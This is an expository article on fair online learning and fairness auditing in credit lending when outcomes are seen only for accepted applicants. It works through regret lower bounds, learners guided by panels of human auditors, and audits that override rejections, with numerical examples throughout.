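To see where the 4β comes from, let β be 1 percentage point and take 100 people of each type from each group in population 1. In group B, 54 people of type 1, 46 of type 2 and all 100 of type 4 would default. Of these 200 people, h₁ accepts the 54 of type 1, so its FPR is 27%. In group A, it accepts 46 of the 200 who would default, so its FPR is 23%, and the gap is 4 points, or 4β. The true positive rates also differ by 4 points, so the same example works for equal TPR.

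### Why the learner has to play safe

The learner should use h₂ in population 1 and h₁ in population 2, but it isn't told which population it faces. The proof has four steps.

1. In population 1, a mixture that gives h₁ a weight of w has a gap of 4βw. To stay within β, w can be at most 1/4. The learner may break the limit with probability δ, so it uses h₁ in any given round with probability at most 0.25 + δ. The same holds for h₂ in population 2.
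2. For the first K rounds, the learner has too little data for its behaviour to depend much on the population. Its probability of using h₂ in population 1 is at most 1 point higher than in population 2, so it is at most 0.26 + δ.
3. In population 1, the learner therefore accepts everyone or rejects everyone with probability at least 1 − (0.25 + δ) − (0.26 + δ) = 0.49 − 2δ. The same is true in population 2.
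4. Those two classifiers have an error rate of 0.5, and the best fair rule has one of 0.25 − 2β. If δ is tiny, the learner's regret is at least 0.12 per round, or 0.12K in total.

The size of K depends on how fast the data reveal the population. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical populations and adds up over independent applicants. Here it is at most 64β² per applicant when β is at most 1/16. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event after t applicants then differs between the two populations by at most

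√(t × 64β² / 2) = β√(32t).

This stays below 0.01 as long as t is at most K = 1/(320,000β²). Substituting β = T^(−α) gives K = T^(2α)/320,000, and the regret is of order T^(2α).

### The size of the trade-off

With a million applicants, the theorem gives the following figures. The third column ignores constants, and the last two show how many rounds the hard phase of the proof lasts.

| α | Slack | Order of regret | K in the published proof | K with a better constant |
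|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 35 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3,500 |

The last row, α = 1/2, is a limiting case, because the theorem requires α to be below 1/2. Regret of order T is no guarantee, since a learner that always accepted everyone would also achieve it. The row with α = 1/3 corresponds to the simple method of exploring first and then stopping.

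For a million applicants, the published proof doesn't establish even one hard round at the first two levels of slack. At α = 1/4, K reaches 1 only when T is about 100 billion. K is this small largely because step 2 allows a difference of only 1 point. If the proof allowed 33 points instead, the learner would still have to accept or reject everyone at least a sixth of the time, and K would be 1/(288β²), the value used in the last column. Even then, the proof would guarantee only about 0.1, 1.4 and 145 extra errors in the three rows.

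The theorem therefore describes how regret grows but is almost no use for predicting regret at practical sample sizes. The upper bound also has an enormous constant, so the theory gives little indication of what a lender with a million applicants could achieve.

*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) gives a similar result with a larger constant, for learners that must keep an expected cost below a limit in every round and that start with one action known to be safe. If that action's expected cost is m below the limit and its reward is r₀ out of 1, the worst-case regret is at least (1 − r₀)/(21m²), given enough rounds. For m = 0.01 and r₀ = 0.5, this is about 240. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on 1/m² is the best possible.

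For a fixed slack, the trade-off matters less as the number of applicants grows. Bechavod and colleagues note that their algorithm can work with any slack β, with expected regret of

Õ(ln(|H|/δ)/β² + √T · ln(|H|/δ)).

The first term is the extra regret from requiring a small slack, and it doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The second is the regret from ordinary learning. The two are equal when the slack β is T^(−1/4), which is 3.2 percentage points for a million applicants and 1 point for 100 million. With a slack of 5 points and a million applicants, the fairness requirement contributes less to this bound than ordinary learning does.

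### A mismatch between the two theorems

The algorithm's guarantee requires the class of rules to include "accept only group A" and "accept only group B". The class used in the lower-bound proof contains neither rule, and the proof as written would not work if they were added.

A learner could then choose between h₁ and h₂ with equal probability. In both populations this mixture has a gap of 2β, with the higher FPR in group B. Using "accept only group A" in place of the mixture with probability about 2β cancels the gap in both populations. If β is 1 point, the resulting rule has an error rate of 24.5%, compared with 23% for the best fair rule. The learner would lose 1.5 points per round, far less than the 12 points in step 4.

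Adding a third population fixes the argument. Let h₁ be the only useful rule, and let its FPR gap be 4β, 0 or −4β depending on the population. In the middle population, where the gap is 0, types 1 and 2 both repay half the time. In the other two, group B's chances of repaying shift by 8β in opposite directions. Mixing in a group-only rule moves all three gaps by the same amount, so it can't bring them closer together. With weight w on h₁, the gaps span 8βw, but the permitted range from −β to β is only 2β wide, so w can be at most 1/4 while the learner can't tell the populations apart. If the middle population is the true one, h₁ is perfectly fair, yet the learner must mostly use rules with an error rate of 0.5. The minimum regret is again of order 1/β², so the trade-off also holds for classes that meet the algorithm's requirements.

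### What fairness costs when every label is visible

This lower bound would hold even for a lender that could observe the outcomes of rejected applicants, because Step 2 assumes the learner has a label for every applicant so far. Under one-sided feedback the learner sees fewer labels and so has less information, which means the bound applies there too.

The learner makes extra errors because it doesn't know which rule is fair, not because fairness conflicts with accuracy. The fair rule is also the most accurate one in each population. Suppose β is 1 point and the learner can't identify the population for 10,000 rounds. Without a fairness requirement, it could pick h₁ or h₂ blindly and lose at most 2 points per round, or 200 extra errors in total. With the requirement, the best it can safely do is give h₁ and h₂ a quarter of the weight each and accept or reject everyone the rest of the time.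 It then loses 14 points per round, or 1,400 extra errors.

Requiring demographic parity would not increase regret here, because h₁ and h₂ both accept half of each group in both populations. The learner can check this without any labels. Pasteris and colleagues prove a more general result: their learner's regret against any rule that satisfies parity is of the same order as the regret of a standard bandit algorithm run separately on each group with no parity requirement.

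Uncertainty also increases the regret caused by fairness between options. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires a learner to choose two options equally often until there is enough data to tell which is better. Over T rounds, this raises the lowest achievable regret from order log T to order log² T. For a million rounds, that is an increase from about 14 to about 190, ignoring constants. The learner sees the reward of every option it chooses, so here too the extra regret does not come from one-sided feedback.

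Xue and colleagues study the rule that similar people must have similar chances of acceptance. This rule needs no slack, but it prevents a lender from switching abruptly from rejection to acceptance at a cut-off. The best way to phase in acceptance depends on how applicants are distributed near the cut-off, and having to learn this pushes the regret above √T when there are many features.

### What missing labels cost

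Without a fairness requirement, the cost of missing labels depends on whether the labels are noisy. Raman and colleagues prove that with noisy labels the lowest achievable regret is between

√(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T).

L, the Littlestone dimension of the class, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any deterministic learner when the learner sees every label and some rule in the class is always right. The lower bound holds even for learners that see every label, so missing labels add at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

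Their algorithm for a finite set of N rules and T applicants takes a weighted vote of the rules and adds an extra chance of acceptance, √(ln N/(2T)). With a million rules and a million applicants, the extra chance is 0.26%, or about 2,600 extra acceptances. The algorithm's regret is at most 3√(T ln N), or about 11,000 here. It never has to reject anyone at random, because a rejection doesn't reveal the applicant's outcome.

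When some rule is always right, missing labels can lead to far more mistakes. Suppose a learner that saw every label would wrongly accept at most M₊ people and wrongly reject at most M₋. Raman and colleagues use a method from Helmbold and colleagues to convert it into a learner that sees labels only for accepted people and makes at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) expected mistakes, where T is the number of applicants. If M₊ and M₋ are both 5 and there are a million applicants, the bound rises from 10 mistakes to about 4,500. Nearly all of the increase comes from wrongful rejections, which the learner can't detect.

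A learner that could choose the order in which it judges people might do better. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) find in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that, for some classes, the number of mistakes such a learner makes on n people grows no faster than log n if the labels have no noise. With noisy labels, the regret is still of order √n at best, up to logarithmic factors.

Missing labels also limit how the learner can stay fair while it learns. In the lower-bound example, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone are equally fair and equally inaccurate. A learner with full labels could reject everyone until it knew which rule was fair, but under one-sided feedback rejecting everyone yields no labels, so the learner has to accept people to find out.

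This doesn't change the order of regret, since either choice makes at most one error per round, but it can change the number of errors considerably. If only 10% of applicants would repay, accepting 10,000 people results in 9,000 defaults, while rejecting them all turns away 1,000 people who would have repaid.

### When the limit is above zero

Theorem 4.1 compares the learner with a rule that has no gap. A regulator is more likely to limit the gap to, say, 5 points and ask how the lender compares with the best rule that meets that limit. The lower bound doesn't apply to that comparison, because the lender can aim for a gap below the limit.

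For example, if the allowed gap is 5 points and there are a million applicants, a lender using the simple method can aim for a gap of 4 points, which leaves a safety margin of 1 point. It then needs no slack, and its regret is still of order T^(2/3). A lender whose allowed gap is exactly zero cannot leave a margin.

Missing labels seem to slow learning in this case. A lender that saw every label could remeasure the gaps each round. After t applicants its measurements would be wrong by about 1/√t, and the errors caused by the safety margin would add up to order √T, or 1,000 for a million applicants. Under one-sided feedback, the simple method gives order T^(2/3), or 10,000, because the lender largely stops seeing the labels it needs once it becomes selective. Theorem 4.1 leaves open whether another method could achieve order √T with the same feedback.

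## Treating similar people alike, as judged by human auditors

Error rates are averages over groups, so a lender can equalise them and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people have similar chances of acceptance. Xue and colleagues' learner satisfies a version of this, but it needs a formula for how similar two people are, which lenders rarely have. In 2018 Gillen and colleagues suggested using a human auditor, who may not be able to write down such a formula but can point out a pair of decisions that looks unfair.

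### Why the auditor does not need the labels

Let π(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier π accepts someone with features x. Each auditor has a private view of how far two people's chances may differ, written d(x, x′), which lies between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of α, the auditor objects to a pair if

π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α.

If an auditor thinks two applicants' chances should differ by at most 10 points and the tolerance is 20 points, she objects to chances of 80% and 40% but not to chances of 65% and 40%.

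This formula doesn't use outcomes, so the auditor can apply it to people the lender rejects, and the lender doesn't have to grant a loan to find out whether a pair is treated unfairly. Under individual fairness, missing labels only prevent the lender from measuring its errors. By contrast, a learner that must equalise false positive rates (FPR) has to accept people it would otherwise reject in order to measure those rates.

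This approach depends on auditors being able to judge similarity without seeing outcomes. An auditor who regards people as similar when they are equally likely to repay may rely on the lender's own records, which show repayment only for accepted applicants. If the lender has never accepted applicants with short credit histories, that auditor has no better evidence about them than the lender does.

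### Learning from a panel that may disagree

In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2023), who also worked on the learner with equal false positive rates, designed a learner that takes objections from a panel. Each of the T rounds has four steps.

1. The learner commits to a mixture π of rules from a class H.
2. A batch of k people arrives, and the learner sees their features.
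3. The learner draws one rule from the mixture, applies it to the whole batch, and sees the labels of the people it accepts.
4. A panel of m auditors looks at everyone's chance of acceptance under π. It names one pair to which at least a share γ of the auditors object, or reports that there is none.

The applicants, their outcomes and the panel can change arbitrarily from round to round. Such changes can make it impossible to equalise error rates, but these auditors compare only people in the same batch, so the learner doesn't need a stable population.

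Suppose five auditors would let the chances of a certain pair differ by at most 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 points. If the actual difference is 35 points, the three strictest auditors object, because a tolerance of 10 points raises their limits to only 15, 20 and 30. If γ is 60%, three objections are enough for the panel to object, so it objects to this pair exactly when the third-strictest auditor does, whatever classifier the lender uses. Every pair has such a decisive auditor, though not always the same person, so the proof can treat the panel as a single auditor for each pair, even if its members contradict one another.

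### Turning objections into training data

When the panel names a pair, the learner adds C made-up copies of each person to its data, labelling the favoured person's copies as defaults and the other person's as repayments. If their chances are 80% and 40% and C is 10, the copies add 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = 14 expected errors. Giving both people a 60% chance would reduce this to 10. The saving of 4 is C times the original gap between their chances.

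For real applicants, the learner uses the halved losses from the method for equal FPRs, in which a rejection always has a loss of 1/2. The result is a contextual combinatorial semi-bandit problem. "Contextual" means that the learner sees some information before it chooses, "combinatorial" means that it picks several options at once and their losses add up, and "semi-bandit" means that it sees the loss of each option it picked and not just the total. The options are "accept" and "reject" for each of the k applicants and 2C copies.

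Bechavod and Roth compare the learner with the most accurate mixture to which no panel would have objected, even at a slightly stricter tolerance of α − ε. Whenever the panel names a pair, the learner's gap on that pair is therefore larger than the comparison mixture's gap by at least ε. Adding up the penalties gives

Cε × (rounds with a violation) + regret ≤ excess penalty,

where the excess penalty is how far the learner's total of errors and fairness penalties exceeds that of the comparison mixture.

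A bound on the excess penalty doesn't settle the matter, because regret can be negative. A learner that treats people unfairly may make fewer errors than the best fair mixture, by up to k per round, and these savings can offset the penalties. The number of rounds with a violation is therefore at most

(excess penalty + kT) / (Cε).

C has to grow with T to keep this small compared with T. But more copies make the learning problem larger and raise the excess penalty.

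With an existing algorithm, Exp2, the excess penalty is of order (2k + 4C)^(3/2) · √(T ln|H|). If C is set to T^(1/5), the regret and the number of rounds with a violation are both of order T^(4/5). Exp2 keeps a weight for every rule, so its time and memory grow in proportion to |H|. A computer can do this for a million rules, but not for the roughly 10^30 rules that 100 yes-or-no criteria allow.

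For larger classes, Bechavod and Roth use follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random examples to the past data and then calls an oracle, a search subroutine, to find the single best rule. The method also requires a small set of applicant profiles such that any two rules disagree on at least one of them. If each rule requires applicants to meet some subset of 20 criteria, 20 profiles are enough, each failing exactly one criterion.

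The auditors need to know each applicant's chance of acceptance, but the method never calculates the mixture of rules that the random examples imply. The learner therefore draws T rules in every round and shows the auditors the average. A single drawn rule would mislead them. If one rule accepts only Ann and another accepts only Beth, each looks unfair, although tossing a coin to choose between them gives both women an even chance. The auditors have to judge those chances as equal even though only one of the women will get a loan. With this averaging, regret and violations are both of order T^(41/45), apart from logarithmic factors.

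These bounds guarantee only that violations become rare in the long run, not that every round is fair. They count unfair rounds rather than unfair pairs, so a round with one unfair pair counts the same as one in which all 45 pairs among ten applicants are unfair. With Exp2, ten applicants per round and ε at 5 points, the term kT/(Cε) falls below T only when C exceeds 200, which takes 320 billion rounds. Until then, the bound does not rule out a violation in every round.

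### Monotone panels and faster learning

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows many other ways of combining objections. The panel must judge each pair separately and by the same rule, and the rule must be monotone, so an extra objection can never cancel a report. For example, a panel could report a pair if the chair objects or if at least four of the five members do. Reporting a pair only when exactly one member objects is not allowed, because a second objection would cancel the report. The members, their number and the rule can change every round.

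If the panel combines objections by a monotone rule, where an extra objection never cancels a report, a single auditor still decides the verdict on each pair, unless the panel always or never reports that pair. When one auditor objects to a pair, everyone stricter about that pair objects too, so five auditors can produce only six patterns of objections instead of 32. As the gap between the two people's chances widens, the auditors object in a fixed order, strictest first, and the panel's verdict changes once, when the deciding auditor objects.

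More flexible panels can require more work from auditors. An auditor with a veto needs to name only one pair she objects to, but without vetoes, each auditor may have to list every such pair. If each named only one and they all chose different pairs, the panel could overlook a pair that most of them consider unfair.

Bechavod also replaces the made-up copies with a penalty added to the loss, so the learning problem no longer grows. The learner estimates its mixture from repeated draws and asks the auditors to apply a tolerance of α − ε/2. If ε is 4 points, the draws measure each applicant's chance to within half a point and the gap between two applicants to within 1 point. Because the auditors' tolerance is 2 points stricter than α, any pair that breaks the limit under the true mixture still shows up as a violation.

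With one-sided labels, regret and violations are both of order T^(5/6). Bechavod's earlier preprint gave a regret of order T^(2/3), which the published version does not repeat. The table omits constants and the effects of k, ε and the class of rules.

| Method | Order of regret and of violations | For a million rounds | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp2 | T^(4/5) | 63,000 | Time and memory proportional to the number of rules |
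| Perturbed leader, Bechavod and Roth | T^(41/45) | 293,000 | T oracle calls per round |
| Perturbed leader, Bechavod | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | About 1/ε² + k²T^(1/3) oracle calls per round |

Exp2 still has the best rate for lenders that can run it. Bechavod's method needs far fewer oracle calls when the number of rounds, T, is very large, but not necessarily when T is a million. To estimate the mixture, it uses 64 ln(2kT/δ)/ε² draws per round, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. That is about 607,000 draws when k = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001. Bechavod and Roth's theorem uses a million draws, but their proof works with T^(38/45), or about 117,000.

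Both papers are theoretical, and neither gives a lower bound. A lender that accepts everyone never treats a pair unfairly, but its regret grows in proportion to T. Bechavod leaves open how many violations a learner with lower regret must commit.

The limit also applies only within a round, so the lender may treat two similar people differently if they apply in different rounds. As Bechavod notes, Gupta and Kamble showed that a learner that must also be consistent across rounds can't avoid regret proportional to T.

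### Whether auditors can recognise an unfair pair

The theorems guarantee only that the learner's decisions will mostly agree with the panel's judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. If the panel sees nothing wrong with favouring one neighbourhood over another, the learner may favour that neighbourhood. Bechavod and Roth cite research on implicit bias and recommend choosing auditors from varied backgrounds and changing the panel's members regularly.

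Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, show how an auditor's bias carries over to a system whose scores stay close to hers. Their auditor compares each decision with the one she would have made. Suppose the system's scores are always within 5 points of hers. If her scores for similar people differ by at most 10 points, the system's differ by at most 20. But if her scores for two similar people differ by more than 40 points, the system's must differ by more than 30.

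Neither Bechavod and Roth nor Bechavod tested a panel of real people. Telukunta and Nadendla review earlier studies that give reasons to expect auditors to disagree. One collected 40 million decisions about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars from 233 countries and territories, and found three broad clusters of moral preferences that don't necessarily align. Another found that people weigh several considerations when they judge fairness, including whether the information used is relevant and reliable. Telukunta and Nadendla also point out that some experiments on race had too few non-white participants to show whether people's judgements depended on their own group. These studies don't measure how often two auditors would object to the same pair of loan applicants, which one would need to know to judge the method.

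A panel can reduce careless mistakes by voting. Suppose each of five auditors wrongly objects to 20% of fair pairs, independently of the others. A majority then wrongly objects to about 6% of them. But a batch of ten applicants contains 45 pairs, so even if every pair were fair, a majority would typically object to two or three. Voting also doesn't correct a prejudice that most of the auditors share.

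If the panels object wrongly, the theorems still hold but are less useful, because they measure regret against fewer mixtures. Suppose half of all applicants would repay and their features show exactly who. If the panels object to any gap in acceptance probability above 20 points, the best remaining mixture might accept safe applicants 60% of the time and risky ones 40% of the time. That mixture would be wrong about 40% of applicants, so an algorithm could have low regret against it and still be of little use to a lender.

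### Why error rates can still differ between groups

Individual fairness doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates (TPR) or equal FPRs. Suppose a panel agrees that applicants with long credit histories may have a 60-point better chance than applicants with short ones. The lender accepts 90% of people with long histories and 30% of people with short ones, whatever their group, so no auditor objects. Among people who would repay, 80% in group A and 40% in group B have long histories. The TPRs are then

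0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in group A,

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 in group B.

The gap is 24 points, and the FPRs can differ for the same reason. Comparing more pairs would not reveal the gap.

A group's TPR is the average chance of acceptance among its good borrowers, so the gap between two groups' TPRs can't exceed the largest difference between any two people's chances. If no two people's chances differed by more than 10 percentage points, the TPR gap would be at most 10 points, but the lender could then hardly distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

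*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. The system treats everyone alike, yet applicants who could have succeeded have good reason to complain. The regret bounds rule out such a learner in the long run if some fair mixture makes far fewer errors, but they don't limit how the remaining errors are distributed across groups.

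Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that group criteria are at least as good as individual ones at diagnosing bias. One-sided feedback weakens the practical case for group criteria that depend on outcomes, but auditors can still compare pairs of people immediately. *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It measures how the harm from individual unfairness is distributed between subgroups and keeps the evidence about each person. A lender could use this measure to see whether one group suffers most of the unfair comparisons, but not whether that group's true positive rate is lower.

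## Auditing a classifier by testing people it rejected

To compare true positive rates (TPR) or false positive rates (FPR) between groups, an auditor has to learn how some rejected people would have turned out, whereas a panel can object to a pair of decisions as soon as it sees them. Das and colleagues therefore let the auditor override rejections, and they ask at how low a cost it can reach a reliable verdict.

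An earlier paper, *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), works out how few decisions an auditor must request from a classifier to estimate the gap in acceptance rates between groups, which can be measured without outcomes. It also covers the case where the firm might alter the classifier after the audit, but leaves equalized odds to future work.

### What the auditor pays for

The auditor starts with the lender's database, which costs nothing to use. It also sees new applicants from the same population. If the classifier accepts a new applicant, the label arrives free of charge. If the classifier rejects the applicant, the auditor pays

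- c_feat to inspect the applicant's features,
- c_feat to obtain the label as well, if the applicant repays,
- c_feat + c_lab to obtain the label, if the applicant defaults.

c_feat stands for expenses such as processing and credit checks, and c_lab for the lender's loss on a bad loan. The audit cost is the expected total. If each inspection costs $20 and each default costs $2,000, then approving 100 rejected applicants, 70 of whom default, costs 100 × 20 + 70 × 2,000 = $142,000.

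Almost all of that cost comes from defaults, so the number of labels is a poor measure of it. In the example lender's group A, 300 of the 400 rejected people would default, and in group B 440 of 700 would. At these rates, overriding 1,000 rejections would produce 750 defaults in A and 629 in B.

The model ignores the interest that the lender earns on test loans that are repaid. It also treats waiting for outcomes as free.

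### Counting until enough labels have appeared

The numerator of a group's TPR is the share of its members who received a loan and repaid it, which can be computed from the database. Only the denominator, the share who would repay a loan, requires new labels. The same is true of the FPR.

The simplest audit, which Das and colleagues use as a baseline, picks a number τ and estimates group A's TPR as follows.

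1. It goes through the past records until it has found τ people from group A who were accepted and repaid.
2. It takes new applicants in order, overrides every rejection, and continues until it has found τ people from group A who repay.
3. It divides τ by the number of people it went through in each step, which gives the numerator and the denominator.

The audit repeats this for the other group and for people who default. It labels the classifier unfair if the largest estimated difference in TPR or FPR exceeds γ + ε/2, halfway between the two limits in the audit's definition.

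The audit stops after finding a fixed number τ of labels of one kind, rather than after testing a fixed number of people, because the auditor doesn't know in advance how common that kind is. A share estimated from τ such cases has a relative error of at most about 1/√τ, however rare the cases are. If only 2% of a group would repay, the audit has to test more people to find τ who would.

While collecting data on group A, the baseline also overrides rejections in group B, which adds the cost of any defaults there. The improved method, RS-Audit, skips everyone outside the group it is currently estimating. It is named after rejection sampling, a statistical technique that discards draws that don't meet a condition. Skipping people works because the TPR can also be written as a ratio of two shares within the group, so the group's size cancels.

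With τ = 1,000, RS-Audit goes through about 2,083 past records from group A to find 1,000 accepted people who repaid, and about 1,724 new applicants from group A to find 1,000 who repay. Its estimate of the TPR is

(1,000 / 2,083) / (1,000 / 1,724) = 1,724 / 2,083 = 0.828.

Apart from small sampling corrections, the costs of the two methods are

baseline: τ × Σ (c_feat · P[f = 0] + c_lab · P[f = 0, Y = 0]) / P[Y = y, A = a],

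RS-Audit: τ × Σ (c_feat · P[f = 0 | A = a] + c_lab · P[f = 0, Y = 0 | A = a]) / P[Y = y | A = a],

where each sum runs over both outcomes y and all groups a. The fraction 1/P[Y = y | A = a] is the number of people from the group that RS-Audit goes through, on average, for each label of the kind it needs. The bracket is the average cost per person.

### The cost for the example lender

Suppose the two groups are equally large, inspections are free and each default costs 1. With τ = 1,000, the audits would cost the following.

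| Label sought | RS-Audit: people | RS-Audit: defaults | Baseline: people | Baseline: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 1,724 | 517 | 3,448 | 1,276 |
| Group A, would default | 2,381 | 714 | 4,762 | 1,762 |
| Group B, would repay | 2,000 | 880 | 4,000 | 1,480 |
| Group B, would default | 2,000 | 880 | 4,000 | 1,480 |
| Total | 8,105 | about 2,990 | 16,210 | about 6,000 |

The first row comes from dividing 1,000 by 0.58, the share of group A who would repay, and multiplying by 0.3, the share whom the lender rejects and who would default. The table includes only defaults that the audit causes. Some accepted applicants default too, but the lender would have had those losses without the audit.

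RS-Audit accepts about 4,440 people whom the classifier rejected, and about 1,450 of them repay. A regulator interested only in equal opportunity could skip the two rows for people who would default, which would reduce defaults to about 1,400.

### Where the saving comes from

Das and colleagues report a similar saving, about 50%, in experiments on the Adult data and the Law School data. The Law School data cover 20,798 students and record whether each passed the bar exam at the first attempt. In both datasets, the groups are men and women. The researchers trained classifiers on part of the data, hid the labels of people the classifiers rejected, and counted each bad label the auditor uncovered as a loss of 1. The classifiers were ordinary logistic regressions, one trained to be fair, a coin toss, and a rule that decided by sex alone. RS-Audit also came close to the true gap with far fewer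 labels than the baseline.

When the two groups have the same error rates and the same share of good borrowers, the formulas give RS-Audit a cost of 2s(1 − s) times the baseline's, where s is one group's share of applicants. RS-Audit therefore costs half as much as the baseline when the groups are equally large, and 18% as much when one group makes up a tenth of applicants.

But both methods waste labels by collecting a new sample for each row of the table. An auditor looking for 1,000 people from group A who repay also finds people from group A who default, and could count them towards the next row. The proof still holds if they do this, because it adds up the probabilities that the individual estimates are wrong, and that sum is an upper limit on the probability that any of them is wrong, even if the estimates share data.

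If the baseline kept all its labels, it would need only enough applicants for the slowest row, about 4,760, and would cause about 1,760 defaults, fewer than the published version of RS-Audit. Keeping all labels would also reduce RS-Audit's defaults, to about 1,600, but its advantage over the baseline would shrink from a half to about a tenth. Skipping the other group would still matter when one group is small. With a minority of 10% and otherwise identical groups, it would cut defaults by about 80% even if both methods reused their labels.

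The auditor could save more by making fuller use of the database, which already shows what share of each group the lender accepts and how those people turn out. The only unknown is the share of rejected people who would repay. Suppose the auditor overrides 200 randomly chosen rejections in each group. In group A, about 50 of the 200 repay, so the estimated TPR is

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.4 × 50/200) = 0.828.

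These 400 overrides would cause about 276 defaults. If the database is large, the standard error of the TPR gap is 2.9 percentage points. RS-Audit with τ = 1,000 has a standard error of 3.1 points and causes about 2,990 defaults. It does worse because it counts accepted people again in the new sample, which adds chance variation to a share already known from the database.

### Why every audit needs some overrides

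Das and colleagues prove that RS-Audit requests close to the smallest possible number of labels, in the sense that its rate of growth can't be improved. In the worst case, any audit that succeeds with probability 1 − δ needs a number of labels of order

Σ P[f = 0 | A = a] / (P[Y = y | A = a] · ε²),

and RS-Audit's requirement is the same apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of labels.

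The proof compares a fair classifier with an unfair one that produces the same records. In the fair case, both groups have the values in the middle column below. In the unfair case, one group has the values in the right-hand column. The figures are for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.

| Out of 100 people | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 15 | 15 |
| Accepted, defaulted | 15 | 15 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 15 | 27 |
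| Rejected, would have defaulted | 55 | 43 |
| TPR | 50% | 36% |

The accepted people are identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot use past data, however much it has, to determine whether 21% or 39% of the rejected people would repay. Each override gives it only limited information about this. The proof measures that information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as does the proof of the learner's trade-off between regret and slack. An auditor with too few overrides must be wrong too often in one of the two cases.

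The theorem shows that the bounds match in rate, but it doesn't compare their constants. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound for this example is about 6 labels, while RS-Audit's guarantee uses about 775,000 for the corresponding estimate. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake would need about 75. The large savings from reusing labels or sampling rejected people directly are therefore consistent with the theorem.

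The auditor in this proof sees decisions and labels but no features. If features predict repayment well, an audit may need fewer labels.

### How large τ has to be

For the guarantee to hold, RS-Audit must set

τ = 576 · ln(8 × number of groups / δ) / ε².

With two groups, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 332,000. The example audit would then go through about 2.7 million applicants and cause about 994,000 defaults.

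The 576 arises because the proof requires more precision than a correct verdict needs. Each estimated share must be within a factor of 1 ± ε/12 of the true share, or within 0.83% when ε is 0.1. A ratio of two such shares can then be at most ε/3 too high or ε/6 too low. In the worst case, one group's rate is too high and the other's is too low, so the gap is wrong by at most ε/2, which is just small enough for a correct verdict. The chance that a given share falls outside its allowed range is at most 2·exp(−τ(ε/12)²/4), and solving for τ gives the factor 4 × 12² = 576.

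In practice, the errors rarely all fall in the worst direction. Under a normal approximation, a τ of about 1,400 would keep the error in the example's TPR gap below 5 percentage points 95% of the time. This τ is less than 1/200 of what the proof requires, but it would still lead to about 4,300 defaults.

The experiments on Adult and Law School used values of τ from 5 to 1,000. They show that RS-Audit can estimate a gap well with far fewer labels than the theorem requires, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee. An auditor who used τ = 1,000 and reported a 95% guarantee for ε = 0.1 would have no proof of it.

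A fixed τ is also larger than necessary when the answer is clear. The example lender has a TPR gap of 34.8 points. If γ is 5 points and ε is 10, the dividing line is at 10 points. With τ = 100, the standard error would be about 9.7 points, and the estimate would still fall on the correct side more than 99% of the time. The audit would cause about 300 defaults.

An auditor doesn't know beforehand that the gap is so large, but it can check the evidence during the audit. In *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) design a test that gathers evidence case by case and stops once there is enough to show compliance or a violation. Das and colleagues' methods have no such stopping rule, so a lender with an enormous gap is audited in the same way, and for just as long, as one close to the limit.

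### Replacing labels with features

Exp-Audit, the third method, reduces the number of defaults by predicting most of the labels. It assumes that in each group, the features of people who would repay follow one distribution and the features of people who would default follow another. Both distributions have unknown parameters but belong to a known exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and exponential distributions.

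The lender's records contain only the accepted part of each distribution. Statisticians call this a truncated sample. Suppose good borrowers' scores are normal with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, and the lender accepts people with scores above 620. The good borrowers in the records then have an average score of about 653, which is 53 points above the average for all good borrowers.

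Exp-Audit corrects this by simulation. It starts from the naive estimate of 653, simulates applicants from a distribution with that mean, and keeps those the classifier would accept. Their average is about 675, above the real accepted borrowers' 653, so the method lowers its estimate. It repeats this until the simulated and real accepted borrowers look alike, which happens at a mean of 600. The auditor must therefore be able to run the classifier on simulated applicants.

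The whole audit has five steps.

1. It divides the accepted people by group and outcome.
2. It estimates the full distribution behind each of these truncated samples.
3. It overrides some rejections, as RS-Audit does, to estimate the share of each group who would repay, but only to within about 10%.
4. It inspects the features of many more new applicants and gives each a proxy label, which is whichever outcome is more likely given the estimates so far.
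5. It counts the proxy labels to get a more precise share, and combines this with the numerators from the database.

Only step 3 causes defaults, and its precision doesn't depend on ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the cost is of order

Σ over groups of [ c_feat · P[f = 0 | A = a] / (q_min · ε²) + Σ over y of c_lab · P[f = 0, Y = 0 | A = a] / P[Y = y | A = a] ],

where q_min is the smaller of the shares who would repay and default. A stricter audit needs more inspections but hardly any more defaults.

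For the example lender, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for step 3 requires about 2,530 labels of each kind. Collecting them would cause about 7,600 defaults, compared with 994,000 for RS-Audit with its own guarantee, but the auditor would have to inspect about 5 million rejected people. Exp-Audit is cheaper overall if an inspection costs less than about a quarter as much as a default, which should be true of most loans.

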